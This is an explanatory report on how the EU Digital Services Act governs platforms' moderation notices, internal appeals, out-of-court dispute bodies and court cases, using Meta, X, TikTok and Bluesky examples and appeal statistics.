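Article 17 of the DSA requires a statement of reasons whenever a provider restricts content or an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. These restrictions include demotion, as a user of X successfully argued in a Dutch court. The duty applies if the provider has the user's electronic contact details, but it doesn't cover deceptive, high-volume commercial content.

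The table compares the main requirements with a notice that says only that an account "doesn't follow our rules", and with one that would help the student:

| What Article 17 requires | "Your account doesn't follow our rules" | A useful notice to the student |
|---|---|---|
| The type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory | Missing | We have removed your photo of 31 October permanently in all countries. |
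| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | Missing | The photo appears to show fresh cuts on a forearm. |
| Any use of automation to find the content or make the decision | Missing | Software found the photo and decided to remove it. |
| The law or rule, and why the content breaks it | Claims only that the account broke some rule | Our rules ban the promotion of self-harm, and we count pictures of fresh wounds. |
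| How to challenge the decision | Missing | You can complain to us, use a dispute settlement body or go to court. |

The student can answer the useful notice in one sentence, by saying that the cuts are make-up. The line about software is also useful, because the student learns from it that a person may not have looked at the photo yet. The platform can provide all this without disclosing a score or explaining how a neural network works internally. If the bathroom tiles actually triggered the classifier, the notice would be wrong about the cause, but the student could still show that the notice's factual claim is false.

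The information must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and it must allow the user to use the available remedies effectively. Platforms can keep some details secret under this wording, but a notice that omits the rule and the post doesn't seem to comply when the platform could safely name both.

### What the DSA Transparency Database reveals

Online platforms, except small ones, must also send their statements of reasons to a public database that the European Commission runs. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from eight large social media platforms from March to October 2024. To see whether reporting had improved, it also compared the database's first 100 days with the last 100 days of that period.

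The platforms always filled in the required fields, so the database looks complete if one checks only for formal compliance. But Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok never used the optional fields, and the other four platforms used only a few of them, in a small fraction of cases. These fields could have provided much of the context that researchers lacked.

A required field can also provide little information. Platforms have to choose a category for each decision, but one category, "scope of platform service", covers things as different as age limits, language, banned goods and nudity. On average, the platforms used it for 42.7% of their statements in the first 100 days and 41.0% in the last 100. YouTube and Snapchat cut their use of it considerably, while Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X increased theirs. These averages appear to give each platform equal weight, but TikTok submitted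 about 1,000 times as many statements as X, so the category's share of all statements could be quite different.

The vagueness makes it hard even for experts to work out what a platform did. On 29 September 2024, Facebook reported an unusually large number of measures against accounts. It gave as its reason a section of Meta's terms on what people may share and do on its products. Tessa and colleagues couldn't tell from this what had happened, and an account holder who received the same explanation wouldn't have been able to either.

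The database's format does allow informative reports when a platform chooses to make them, as LinkedIn did on 11 September 2024. It reported a surge of decisions on comments with election misinformation under the specific category for harm to civic discourse or elections. According to the entries, people had made almost all the decisions, and the comments were about 45 days old. These details let the researchers connect the surge to the period around the European elections.

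Disclosure of automation is only useful if it is accurate. X reported that people had made 99% of its recent decisions without automation. It also reported moderating posts with no delay after publication, and most of these decisions concerned synthetic media, such as deepfakes. Tessa and colleagues consider this combination implausible, because deepfakes are hard for people to detect in large numbers. On almost all the other platforms, faster moderation went with more automation. An earlier study had also found that X's entries contradicted its own transparency reports. A user who relied on such a statement might believe that a person had considered the context of a post when only software had processed it.

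On 10 May 2024, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements in which it reported moderating content before the content was published. These errors affected only about 0.1% of its statements that day, but a simple automatic check would have caught them, which suggests that TikTok didn't look closely at what it sent.

Even with better reporting, outsiders couldn't use the database to check whether a stated reason was true, because it doesn't link statements to posts. Entries also don't show how the platform presented the decision to the user, whose notice may have been clearer or more confusing than the entry. New EU rules on access to platforms' internal data may let vetted researchers make some of these checks.

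Tessa and colleagues mention two projects that used language models to link statements of reasons to the relevant clauses of a platform's terms. If outsiders can do this with only the brief entry, a platform that has the post and knows which rule it applied should find it much easier to name the clause in the notice.

### Whether explanations make a difference

Some evidence suggests that explanations change how people see a decision and what they do next. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users shortly after moderators had removed one of their posts, and found that 37% didn't understand why. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

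*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined user behaviour in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Explanations were associated with lower odds that moderators would remove a user's later posts, and those from human moderators were not significantly more effective than those from bots. This suggests that even automated explanations can help, which matters for platforms that make millions of decisions a day.

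In both studies, however, moderators chose who received an explanation, and they may have favoured people who had made an honest mistake and would have behaved well anyway. *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms* (Matias, 2019) avoided this problem with a randomised experiment in a Reddit science community. Displaying the rules in a discussion raised newcomers' compliance by more than eight percentage points. This is good evidence that information changes behaviour, but the experiment tested showing people rules in advance rather than giving them reasons after a penalty.

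These outcomes are also poor measures of whether explanations help people who did nothing wrong. If the beautician stops posting harmless photos after a false strike, fewer of their posts will be removed, and a study would count this as a success. A sense of fairness can also mislead, since a fluent but false explanation may persuade someone to accept a mistaken decision. A better test would send detailed notices to a random half of all flagged users and short notices to the rest. Because the platform wouldn't know in advance who had been wrongly flagged, independent reviewers could check a sample of decisions from each group. The study could then compare how often the mistaken decisions were corrected.

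## Appeals inside the platform

In an internal appeal, a user asks the platform to reconsider its decision. For an ordinary post, this is usually the only remedy cheap and quick enough to be worth trying.

### From the notice to the result

To appeal the removal of the Halloween photo, the student can normally follow a link in the notice. Users have months to do this. Meta, for example, gives people 180 days to appeal a suspension, according to the American association AARP. Depending on the platform, the student may be able to pick a reason from a list, write a few sentences or attach a file. Software, a person or both then check the photo against the rule again. If the student wins, the platform restores the photo and should also delete the strike.

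To get the mistake corrected, the student has to know what the platform thinks the photo shows and be able to reply that the cuts are make-up. Whoever decides the appeal must consider the reply and be free to disagree with the first decision. The result has to come while people still care about the photo, and it has to undo the whole penalty, including any loss of reach. If one of these conditions is missing, the others may not help much. For example, even an excellent reviewer may uphold the removal if the student couldn't mention the make-up.

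Some appeals fail before anyone considers them. When Fran Soza Martínez, the journalist in Berlin, followed Meta's link, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't submitted any. Ströbele Romero also describes PRAZZLE Arts, an art platform run from Hamburg. It paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises access to human support staff, but its founder reached a person only once, and that person couldn't help. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, who wrote that people with disabled accounts often can't appeal, or find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable".

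### What Article 20 requires

Article 20 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users in the EU a legal right to an internal appeal against removals, demotions, account suspensions and limits on earning money, though small companies are exempt. Complaining is free, and users have at least six months from the day they learn of the decision. People whose reports the platform rejected can complain too, so someone who reports a death threat and is told it breaks no rule has the same right to appeal as the student. The system can therefore correct false negatives as well as false positives.

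The platform must make it easy to complain and let users support their complaints properly. If a complaint shows that the content broke neither the law nor the platform's rules, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must do the same if the complaint shows that the user's conduct didn't warrant the penalty, so people who did break a rule can still argue that a permanent ban was too harsh. The platform must also explain its decision on the complaint and mention outside remedies, such as dispute settlement bodies.

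Platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely solely on automated means. This rule applies only to complaints, so software can still remove the student's photo by itself. An EU user who received an automatic rejection like the one in the Al-Shifa case would have a strong argument that it was unlawful.

It is less clear how much the human has to do. A company could have an employee confirm hundreds of software recommendations an hour and say that a person took part in each decision. It would be hard to call this "diligent", as Article 20 also requires, but the article sets no minimum amount of attention. It also sets no deadline in days and only requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner.

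The DSA also requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones, after first warning them. Otherwise, a few spammers could delay everyone else's appeals.

### The Commission's case against Meta

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, users did not seem able to add an explanation or supporting evidence to an appeal. Under such a system, the student could tell Meta that it was wrong but not that the cuts were make-up. A reviewer would have the same photo and rule as the software, and could reach a different result only by applying the rule better.

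Ireland's media regulator had referred dozens of user complaints to the investigation. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had changed its appeals process since the DSA came into force. A final decision against Meta could have led to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The case ended without a fine. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made Meta's promises legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta must add a text box where users can explain an appeal and let them attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). A user like the Texan who suspected a bikini photo was the problem could then send proof of her age and her friend's. If the notice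 didn't name a photo, she would still have to guess which one to write about.

*Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Commission has closed this part of its investigation but says this doesn't mean it has found Meta compliant. The Commission can open new proceedings, but none about Meta's moderation or complaints process are under way. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe this year, wants Meta to say who will examine the evidence and how much of this it will automate, and to set deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. The commitments, as reported, cover none of these points, and a text box achieves little unless someone who can overturn the decision considers what the user wrote.

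### How many appeals succeed in the EU

Internal appeals correct many decisions. Users appealed 165 million decisions under the DSA in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The total includes decisions made by people as well as software, and only those that users appealed, so 30% is not the error rate of automated moderation. The reversal rate also counts a restored comment the same as a restored account.

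The appeals come to about 226,000 a day. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, all the platforms together would need roughly 2,400 people working eight hours a day. In the earlier example, checking every flagged item under a single rule on one platform took about 3,000 people, even at a minute per item. Appeals are a much smaller task because most users never file one. Their number would probably rise if appealing became easier, but the cost of reviewers alone doesn't seem a good reason to leave appeals to software.

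### AI and appeals at Meta

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would hand more enforcement to advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said people would keep "a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. The Next Web describes the announcement as giving AI more power to judge accounts and handle the appeals. Months later, Meta laid off thousands of employees, including some who had done this work.

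Both descriptions could be accurate if software does most of the review and a person approves the result. Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether human review was guaranteed, and how an appeal could work if the system that imposed the ban also assessed the complaint. Meta did not answer either question.

Camille Hanson, who taught English online with her husband from Portugal, learned in March that Meta had flagged their accounts for deletion. Meta accused them of fraud and deception but never said which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, telling her that it would permanently delete all her information and that she could not request another review. The Next Web calls the rejection automated, which would be hard to reconcile with the "key role" that Meta says people play in such appeals. An automated rejection would probably also break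 Article 20, because the Hansons work from Portugal. If the reply contained nothing else, it also lacked the reasons and the information about outside remedies that the article requires.

EU law doesn't protect Jasmine Ault, the Toronto woman who found suspicious login attempts. *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that she lost 20 years of memories and could reach only AI chatbots. According to a CBC report relayed by SmarterArticles, Meta closed her appeal within minutes and told her she couldn't appeal again. She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, hoping to reach a person, but got another chatbot, which closed her case because she had "reached her limit of support interactions".

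Other users describe similarly fast rejections. ABC7 News' *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored* quotes Tina Peterson, who used her account for her design work, as saying Meta permanently banned her within 20 or 30 minutes of her appeal. A reviewer can judge a single photo in less than a minute, so a fast rejection doesn't prove that no person was involved. But nobody could properly investigate a possible hack in a few minutes, so a fast rejection is worrying in a case like Ault's.

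The process can also prevent staff from correcting a mistake they know about. Laetitia Van Ruymbeke, also from Toronto, received an email from the "Meta Pro Team" saying that Meta had already acknowledged an error with her Instagram account, but that the system had closed all review channels and the team couldn't reverse the ban (Foran, 2026, *This Toronto woman was kicked off Instagram and she doesn’t know why*). Platforms have no good reason to apply limits on appeals to their own employees, though they do need them for users because spammers would otherwise never stop appealing.

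Meta blames older tools for the five bans the New York Times asked about. It says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. These claims don't explain why appeals failed to correct the bans.

Meta's new AI support assistant typically responds in under five seconds, and most people who gave feedback reported a positive experience. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta credits AI with helping to raise the success rate for recovering hacked accounts by more than 30% in the US and Canada. This is a relative increase, so the rate could have gone from 30% to 39% or from 60% to 78%.

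Making accounts too easy to recover is also risky. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's support chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. Someone who has stolen an account can tell the same story as its owner, so a platform has to verify people's identities before it believes them. Verification takes time, but it shouldn't stop an owner with good evidence from reaching someone who can examine that evidence.

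### Why a second review can repeat the first mistake

Even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people, it may be a poor judge of its own mistakes. Suppose that of 1,000 innocent accounts, human staff would wrongly ban 100 and the AI wrongly bans 87, or 13% fewer. All 87 owners appeal. These are probably difficult cases, so assume that a person who examines them carefully still gets half of them wrong:

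| Who decides the appeals | Wrongful bans that remain |
|---|---|
| The same AI, with the same information | 87 |
| A person who confirms the AI's decision without checking in 70% of cases | 74 |
| A person who examines every case | 44 |

The person who reviews every case is less accurate than the AI overall but still corrects about half of its errors, because the two make different mistakes. Most of this benefit disappears if the person usually defers to the AI.

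Reviewing appeals with a slightly different model may not help much either. In the study by Gomez and colleagues, two equally accurate versions of a model gave the same verdict on about 92% of difficult texts. Automatically rejecting appeals when the model is confident is especially risky because models tend to be overconfident. Some of the platform's worst mistakes would then never reach a human reviewer.

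A human reviewer can also repeat the software's mistake by reading the rule the same way. In the EU, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, so most users who appeal are asking a company to reconsider how it applied its own rule. After the Moscow attack, Meta's reviewers upheld all three removals, which was correct under Meta's rule. Only the Oversight Board questioned the rule itself, which internal reviewers usually have no authority to do.

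The best evidence on deference comes from *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people let more of an AI's mistakes stand when correcting them took extra effort. The participants weren't moderators deciding appeals, but a platform could easily create the same conditions. If a reviewer can uphold a ban with one click but has to fill in a form to overturn it, more wrongful bans will probably stand.

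Time pressure is likely to make this worse. *Power Echoes* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement. A human moderator confirmed the ban on the former teacher in London before Meta admitted it was wrong, so adding human review is not enough to correct every mistake.

Platforms could reduce reviewers' deference to the software by hiding its decision until the reviewer has made their own, and by making it equally easy to uphold or overturn a ban. They could also mix in old cases the software is known to have gotten wrong, and check how often each reviewer notices the error.

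A platform could use several reviewers for difficult cases. *Venire* (2024) describes a system for volunteer-run communities that predicts which cases moderators would disagree on and sends those to a panel. Moderators who tried it on real cases resolved difficult ones more confidently. That doesn't mean their decisions were more accurate, but a panel makes the result depend less on which moderator gets the case. Panels are expensive, so a large platform might reserve them for appeals against permanent bans.

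### What a late reversal can still repair

Bluesky's public records show how long wrong decisions can last. Singh and colleagues examined 206,724 post labels that Bluesky had reversed and measured the time from the creation of the post to the reversal. Their figures for how quickly Bluesky applies each label help to interpret the results:

| Label | Median time from post to label | Median time from post to reversal |
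|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 10 seconds | 21 hours |
| Graphic media | 5 seconds | 1.5 days |
| Sexual | 6 seconds | 3.4 days |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 12–15 days |
| Intolerant | 13 days | 12–15 days |
| Spam | 2 seconds | 44–47 days |

These times include the period before the user complained, so they don't measure how long appeals take. The researchers think that many reversals followed complaints, but the records don't confirm this. The two columns also cover different sets of posts, since most labels are never reversed. Still, Bluesky applies spam labels so quickly that a typical wrong one probably stayed in place for almost six weeks. A wrong "rude" label probably lasted much less time, because moderators usually add it more than a week after the post.

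The damage depends on when people would have seen the post. Suppose a post gets half of its remaining views each day. If a platform hides it immediately and restores it after 21 hours, 55% of its views are still to come. After 3.4 days only 9% are left, and after six weeks almost none are. A post that gets a wrong label after 8.4 days has already had more than 99% of its views, so the label does little harm to its reach.

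By default, Bluesky puts a warning in front of posts labelled as self-harm but hides those labelled as spam. Almost all posts with a spam label are replies, and few people will return to a conversation after six weeks to read one. The reversal still clears the author's record, but it hardly helps them take part in the discussion.

Losing an account can do lasting damage, because restoring it doesn't bring back clients who went elsewhere in the meantime. After Instagram removed PRAZZLE Arts, festivals and other partners began to question whether it was stable, and some stopped replying. Ault, who works in marketing, said that potential clients could no longer see her portfolio.

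Users may face the same mistake again after their accounts are restored. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright, and restored it again. Platforms could reduce this risk by recording why an appeal succeeded and requiring a person to check that record before banning the account again.

A platform that wrongly hid a post could also recommend it again as if it were new, to make up for some of the lost views. This wouldn't help a post announcing a concert that has already taken place, so platforms should decide appeals about time-sensitive posts first.

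## Review by outside bodies, regulators and courts

If a platform rejects a student's appeal over a removed Halloween photo, someone outside the company may still review the decision. In the EU, the student can go to a dispute settlement body, which usually charges nothing but can't force the platform to comply. A court can order the platform to restore the photo, but a lawsuit may take years. Regulators also accept complaints, but they rarely decide whether a particular photo should be restored.

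### How a dispute settlement body works

Article 21 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, gives users, including people whose reports a platform rejected, the right to an outside review of decisions they can appeal internally. The wording doesn't require them to finish an internal appeal first. National regulators certify the review bodies for up to five years, after checking that they have the necessary expertise, are independent of platforms and users, and don't pay their members based on who wins. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine, and users can choose any that covers their platform and language.

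One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* describes the procedure:

1. The student fills in a short online form within six months of the removal.
2. The Centre checks that it covers this kind of dispute and has enough information.
3. It asks the platform for the photo and waits up to 30 days.
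4. If the photo arrives, experts compare it with the platform's own rules, including any human rights exceptions, and uphold or overturn the removal. If it doesn't, the Centre can make a default decision, which is a ruling for the user because the platform did not supply the content.
5. The Centre informs both sides, and the platform decides whether to restore the photo.

The European Commission's original draft of the Digital Services Act would have bound platforms to the decisions of out-of-court dispute settlement bodies. Verfassungsblog's *The Digital Services Act wants you to “sue” Facebook over content decisions* (2021) objected that such "quasi-courts" were incompatible with EU law. The final version requires both sides to engage "in good faith" but gives the bodies no power to impose a settlement.

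An out-of-court dispute settlement body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a guide by the Czech regulator CTU. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. By then hardly anyone will look at a restored Halloween photo, but someone who lost an account with ten years of messages would still be glad to have it back.

The Centre charges platforms a fee for each case, and its start-up money came from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. The Centre says it is independent of Meta, and its decisions give little reason to suspect that it favours the company. Platforms might worry instead about bias towards users. Users choose which body hears their case and the platform pays, so a body that often sides with users could attract more cases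 and earn more.

### What Appeals Centre Europe decided

From April 2025 to March 2026, the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them within its scope. It reviewed the content in 2,907 cases, overturning 1,714 of the platforms' decisions and upholding 1,193. It also made 7,378 default decisions.

| What the platform did | Disputes in scope | Decided after reviewing the content | Overturned after review |
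|---|---|---|---|
| Removed content | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Left reported content up | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended an account | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | about 12,400 | 2,907 | 59% |

The overall 59% figure mainly reflects abuse that platforms failed to remove, because almost three quarters of the reviewed cases concerned content they had left up. More than 1,000 of these cases came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech or work on online safety. They probably choose clear violations, and the Centre agreed with them in 68% of the reviewed cases.

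The 52% for removed content is more relevant to false positives, but it isn't an error rate either, since people who believe they did nothing wrong are more likely to complain. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 5% of the removals are wrong. If one in 1,000 wrongly treated users goes to an outside body, and one in 20,000 of the others does, the body will receive 50 justified complaints and about 48 unjustified ones. Even if it judges every case correctly, it will overturn 51% of the removals it reviews.

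The figures are more useful for showing where to look for mistakes. The Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals under rules on restricted goods, and 111 of 229 under rules on nudity and sexual activity. In one of its cases, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude although the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The photographer complained in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. The Centre also overturned 10 of 18 removals for suicide and self-harm, the category of the student's photo, but that is too few cases to draw much of a conclusion.

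Counting default decisions as errors can make the platforms look much worse. The Centre would then have found them wrong in 88% of cases. Tech Policy Press (2025) included default decisions when it reported that more than three quarters of the Centre's first 1,500 decisions went against the platform, either because it was wrong or because it hadn't supplied the content.

### The bans that nobody reviewed

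The Centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and they quickly became its largest category. It received more than 14,000 requests, over 5,000 of them in scope, but could review the content in fewer than 150. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible Facebook and Instagram disputes.

These results give almost no indication of how many of the bans were wrong. Suppose the Centre reviewed 150 of exactly 5,000 bans and overturned 53. The share of all bans that were wrong could be anywhere from about 1%, if the other 4,850 were all justified, to about 98%, if none of them were. Default decisions don't narrow this range, because the Centre makes them without seeing what the user posted. The 35% overturn rate may not be typical of all the bans either, because platforms may find it easiest to supply the content when the violation is obvious.

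Among the cases it did review, the Centre upheld TikTok's ban on a Dutch user who had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. It overturned the ban on a Romanian user accused of hate speech because the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok followed the decision to overturn the ban.

The Centre can't help with many of the most serious cases, because it doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts. It couldn't have helped a father in Mark's position, or someone banned for what a hacker posted. The Centre has good reason to exclude abuse images, since a private organisation can't simply ask a platform to send it material that is illegal to possess. But many people accused of child exploitation say that the flagged picture was an ordinary family or holiday photo, and they are the people who most need an independent person to look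 at it. One possible solution is to let specially authorised reviewers examine such images on the platform's premises.

Another body may have a wider scope, such as the Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia, which is certified for illegal content of every kind. But the Hungarian body has rejected complaints about accounts suspended after a hack, reasoning that they involved no distinct decision a user could challenge under Article 21. This reading seems harsh, because the platform did decide to suspend the account, even if the hacker's conduct was the reason.

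### Why platforms withhold the content

When a platform suspends an account, the Centre asks it for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find the post, although the user has supplied all the details the platforms agreed were necessary. Sometimes they send only the user's profile bio. Some claim that Article 21 doesn't cover bans for repeated violations. This is hard to accept, because the article covers account suspensions and makes no exception for repeat offenders.

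The Centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, said in Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* that platforms often blame "operational limitations". *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives examples of such limitations. Some companies spread their moderation records over several systems, so collecting one account's history takes a lot of work. The platforms' complicated procedure for registering the Austrian body hindered about 44% of its admissible cases.

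This may well be true, but it isn't much of a defence, because if a company can't find the post that led to a ban, its staff can't properly review the ban either.

YouTube said in October 2025 that it had withheld content because the Centre lacked the safeguards necessary for sharing user data, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube had sent no content by then, so the Centre had been able to decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. The privacy concern is reasonable, because a removed video can show people who never agreed to let reviewers in Dublin watch it. But a contract was apparently enough to address it, as YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement with the Centre and sent its first videos or other content. YouTube still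 maintains that the DSA doesn't cover comments.

Platforms also have little to lose by staying silent. They may have to pay a fee after a default decision, but they can ignore the result. Platforms, dispute settlement bodies and regulators are now discussing common standards. A regulator could do more by treating repeated failure to supply content as a breach of the duty to act in good faith, which would give platforms more reason to cooperate.

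### Whether platforms follow the decisions

The best figures on this come from User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin. Eder and Russo work there, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice. Both organisations would benefit if platforms took dispute settlement more seriously, so they have an interest in showing that it finds many mistakes.

User Rights considered the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded in 2025. The rate was 72.1% in cases with a substantive legal review, which is a better guide because it should exclude wins by default. In disputes over restricted content that the platform was supposed to supply, User Rights decided 66% of cases based on missing information, nearly always for the user. Other bodies report lower rates. According to Commission figures cited by Stieffatre in *In Europe, DSA has been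 used past 2 years to challenge*, dispute settlement bodies overturned 52% of more than 1,800 decisions by Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. The bodies receive different cases, so these rates don't show which is strictest.

In 35.8% of completed cases, the platform corrected its decision soon after User Rights forwarded the complaint. The platform's own reversal is fairly strong evidence of a mistake, although it may sometimes have given way just to save time. More than half of the cases at one platform ended this way, compared with only about 2% at another.

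User Rights also tracks what platforms do after its decisions. Platforms treated the content as it recommended in 64.9% of cases, including cases where it agreed with the platform. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Complainants got what they had asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta. The cases against Meta may have been weaker or harder to resolve, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. TikTok's record suggests that a very large platform can follow most of these decisions.

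Appeals Centre Europe can't calculate such rates because platforms don't consistently tell it what they have done. It has made more than 1,000 decisions on complaints by the three organisations and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, another group submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram. The Centre has reviewed 20 of these disputes and found that all the comments broke Meta's rules, but several are still online. The Centre's lack of binding power therefore hurts victims of abuse as well as people whose posts a platform wrongly removed.

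### What the Oversight Board can hear

Meta has promised to carry out the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, so in this respect the Board is more powerful than a dispute settlement body. It also takes appeals from users outside the EU. Users can appeal once Meta has made its final decision to remove a post or leave it up. The Board receives hundreds of thousands of appeals a year but issues only a few dozen decisions. It chooses cases that raise wider questions, such as the one about the Moscow attack footage.

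Someone who has lost an account can't appeal to the Board, because its rules define users' appeals by the post in dispute, and a ban is a decision about a person, even when a single post triggered it. Meta can still refer such a case, as it did with Donald Trump's suspension in 2021 and with the ban that the Board upheld in June 2026, so the company whose decision is in dispute controls access to the review. Meta and the Board could change this, since it comes from their own rules, not from law. Even then, the Board would hear only a few of the millions of cases, so its principles for bans would probably help more people than its individual rulings.

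### Complaints to regulators

Each EU country has a regulator that handles complaints about breaches of the DSA. The German regulator received more than 2,000 in 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2026). Most were about inadequate reasons for decisions or hard-to-use systems for reporting illegal content. Most also concerned very large platforms with their European headquarters in Ireland, so the German regulator passed them on to its Irish counterpart, and how they are handled depends on the Irish regulator's priorities.

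A regulator can also turn down a complaint. In March 2025, the Dutch consumer and market authority, ACM, rejected a request to take action against X from Danny Mekić, who was already suing the company. The Dutch state secretary for justice told parliament that ACM sets its own priorities and may consider whether a court is already handling a dispute (van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*). Avoiding duplicate work makes sense, but one person's lawsuit doesn't examine how a platform treats everyone else. Complaints can matter more in large numbers. Dozens reached the Commission's investigation of Meta's internal appeals, and that investigation led to binding commitments.

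### Danny Mekić's case against X

In October 2023 Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, criticized the EU's plan to scan private chats for child abuse images in a post on X. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography and linked to a news article on the plan. X's software flagged the post as possible child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account. His name no longer appeared in search suggestions, and his posts disappeared from search results and from the feeds of people who didn't follow him.

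X didn't tell him any of this. He heard about the restriction from other users who couldn't find him. X lifted it after five days, when a further review showed that the post broke no rule, but didn't tell him that either. It first answered his questions with an automatic message saying that a specialist would look at his request. X's lawyers told him which post had caused the restriction only in January 2024, after he had gone to court.

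Mekić represented himself in the European Small Claims Procedure, a simplified process for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. He asked for $1.87, the share of his subscription fee for the days when he hadn't received the full service. X replied that the case was too complex for this procedure and that complying with his other demands would cost more than €5,000. The judge disagreed because the limit applies to the value of the individual claim, not to its effects on other cases.

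The Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that X had broken its contract. X's terms allowed it to suspend a paid service at any time and for any reason, but the court considered this clause unfair to consumers and refused to apply it. It also found a breach of Article 17 of the DSA, which requires a statement of reasons. X's automatic message didn't mention a restriction, and its January letter didn't explain how to challenge it. X argued that it couldn't be expected to send such notices because its platform had so many posts. The court replied that the law sets stricter requirements for large platforms.

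According to Golunova's *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (2024), the court ordered X to pay the $1.87 and the costs of the case, and to give Mekić a proper point of contact. It did not order a new statement of reasons because X had by then explained the restriction and lifted it.

Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believes this was the first award of damages under the DSA. He notes that the court left some important questions open, such as whether users without paid accounts can also claim damages. Mekić's restriction was also unusually easy to prove, because anyone could search for his name. A user whose posts appear lower in other people's feeds would have much less evidence.

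### Automated decisions under data protection law

Mekić also sued X under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and won that case a day earlier. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

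X argued that the account restriction wasn't an automated decision because people had set up the detection system. The Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024) rejected this argument, holding that a person must take part in the restriction decision itself, examine all the relevant information and have the authority to change the result. An employee who confirms hundreds of software decisions an hour would hardly meet this standard. A court could reasonably read the DSA's separate rule on human involvement in appeals the same way.

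The court also considered the effects significant. Mekić used his account professionally, and if X had reported him to NCMEC, he might have had trouble entering the United States. X denied reporting him. The judge accepted that X may restrict an account while it investigates possible abuse, but objected to its silence. He ordered X to give Mekić his data and an explanation, or pay €4,000 for each day it delayed.

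Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, both on credit checks, could help other users. In SCHUFA, decided in December 2023, a bank refused a person a loan after a German agency calculated their credit score. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. By the same logic, a platform might not avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the classifier recommends. But the case involved two separate companies, so a court would have to extend the Court's reasoning to content moderation.

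Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer had a right to an understandable explanation of how the system had actually used the data. A mathematical formula wouldn't be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result could help. An explanation for Mekić might take a single sentence, since the Amsterdam court described X's system as one that looks for certain words. A large language model's decision would be much harder to explain, because the reasons it generates often don't reflect what determined its verdict.

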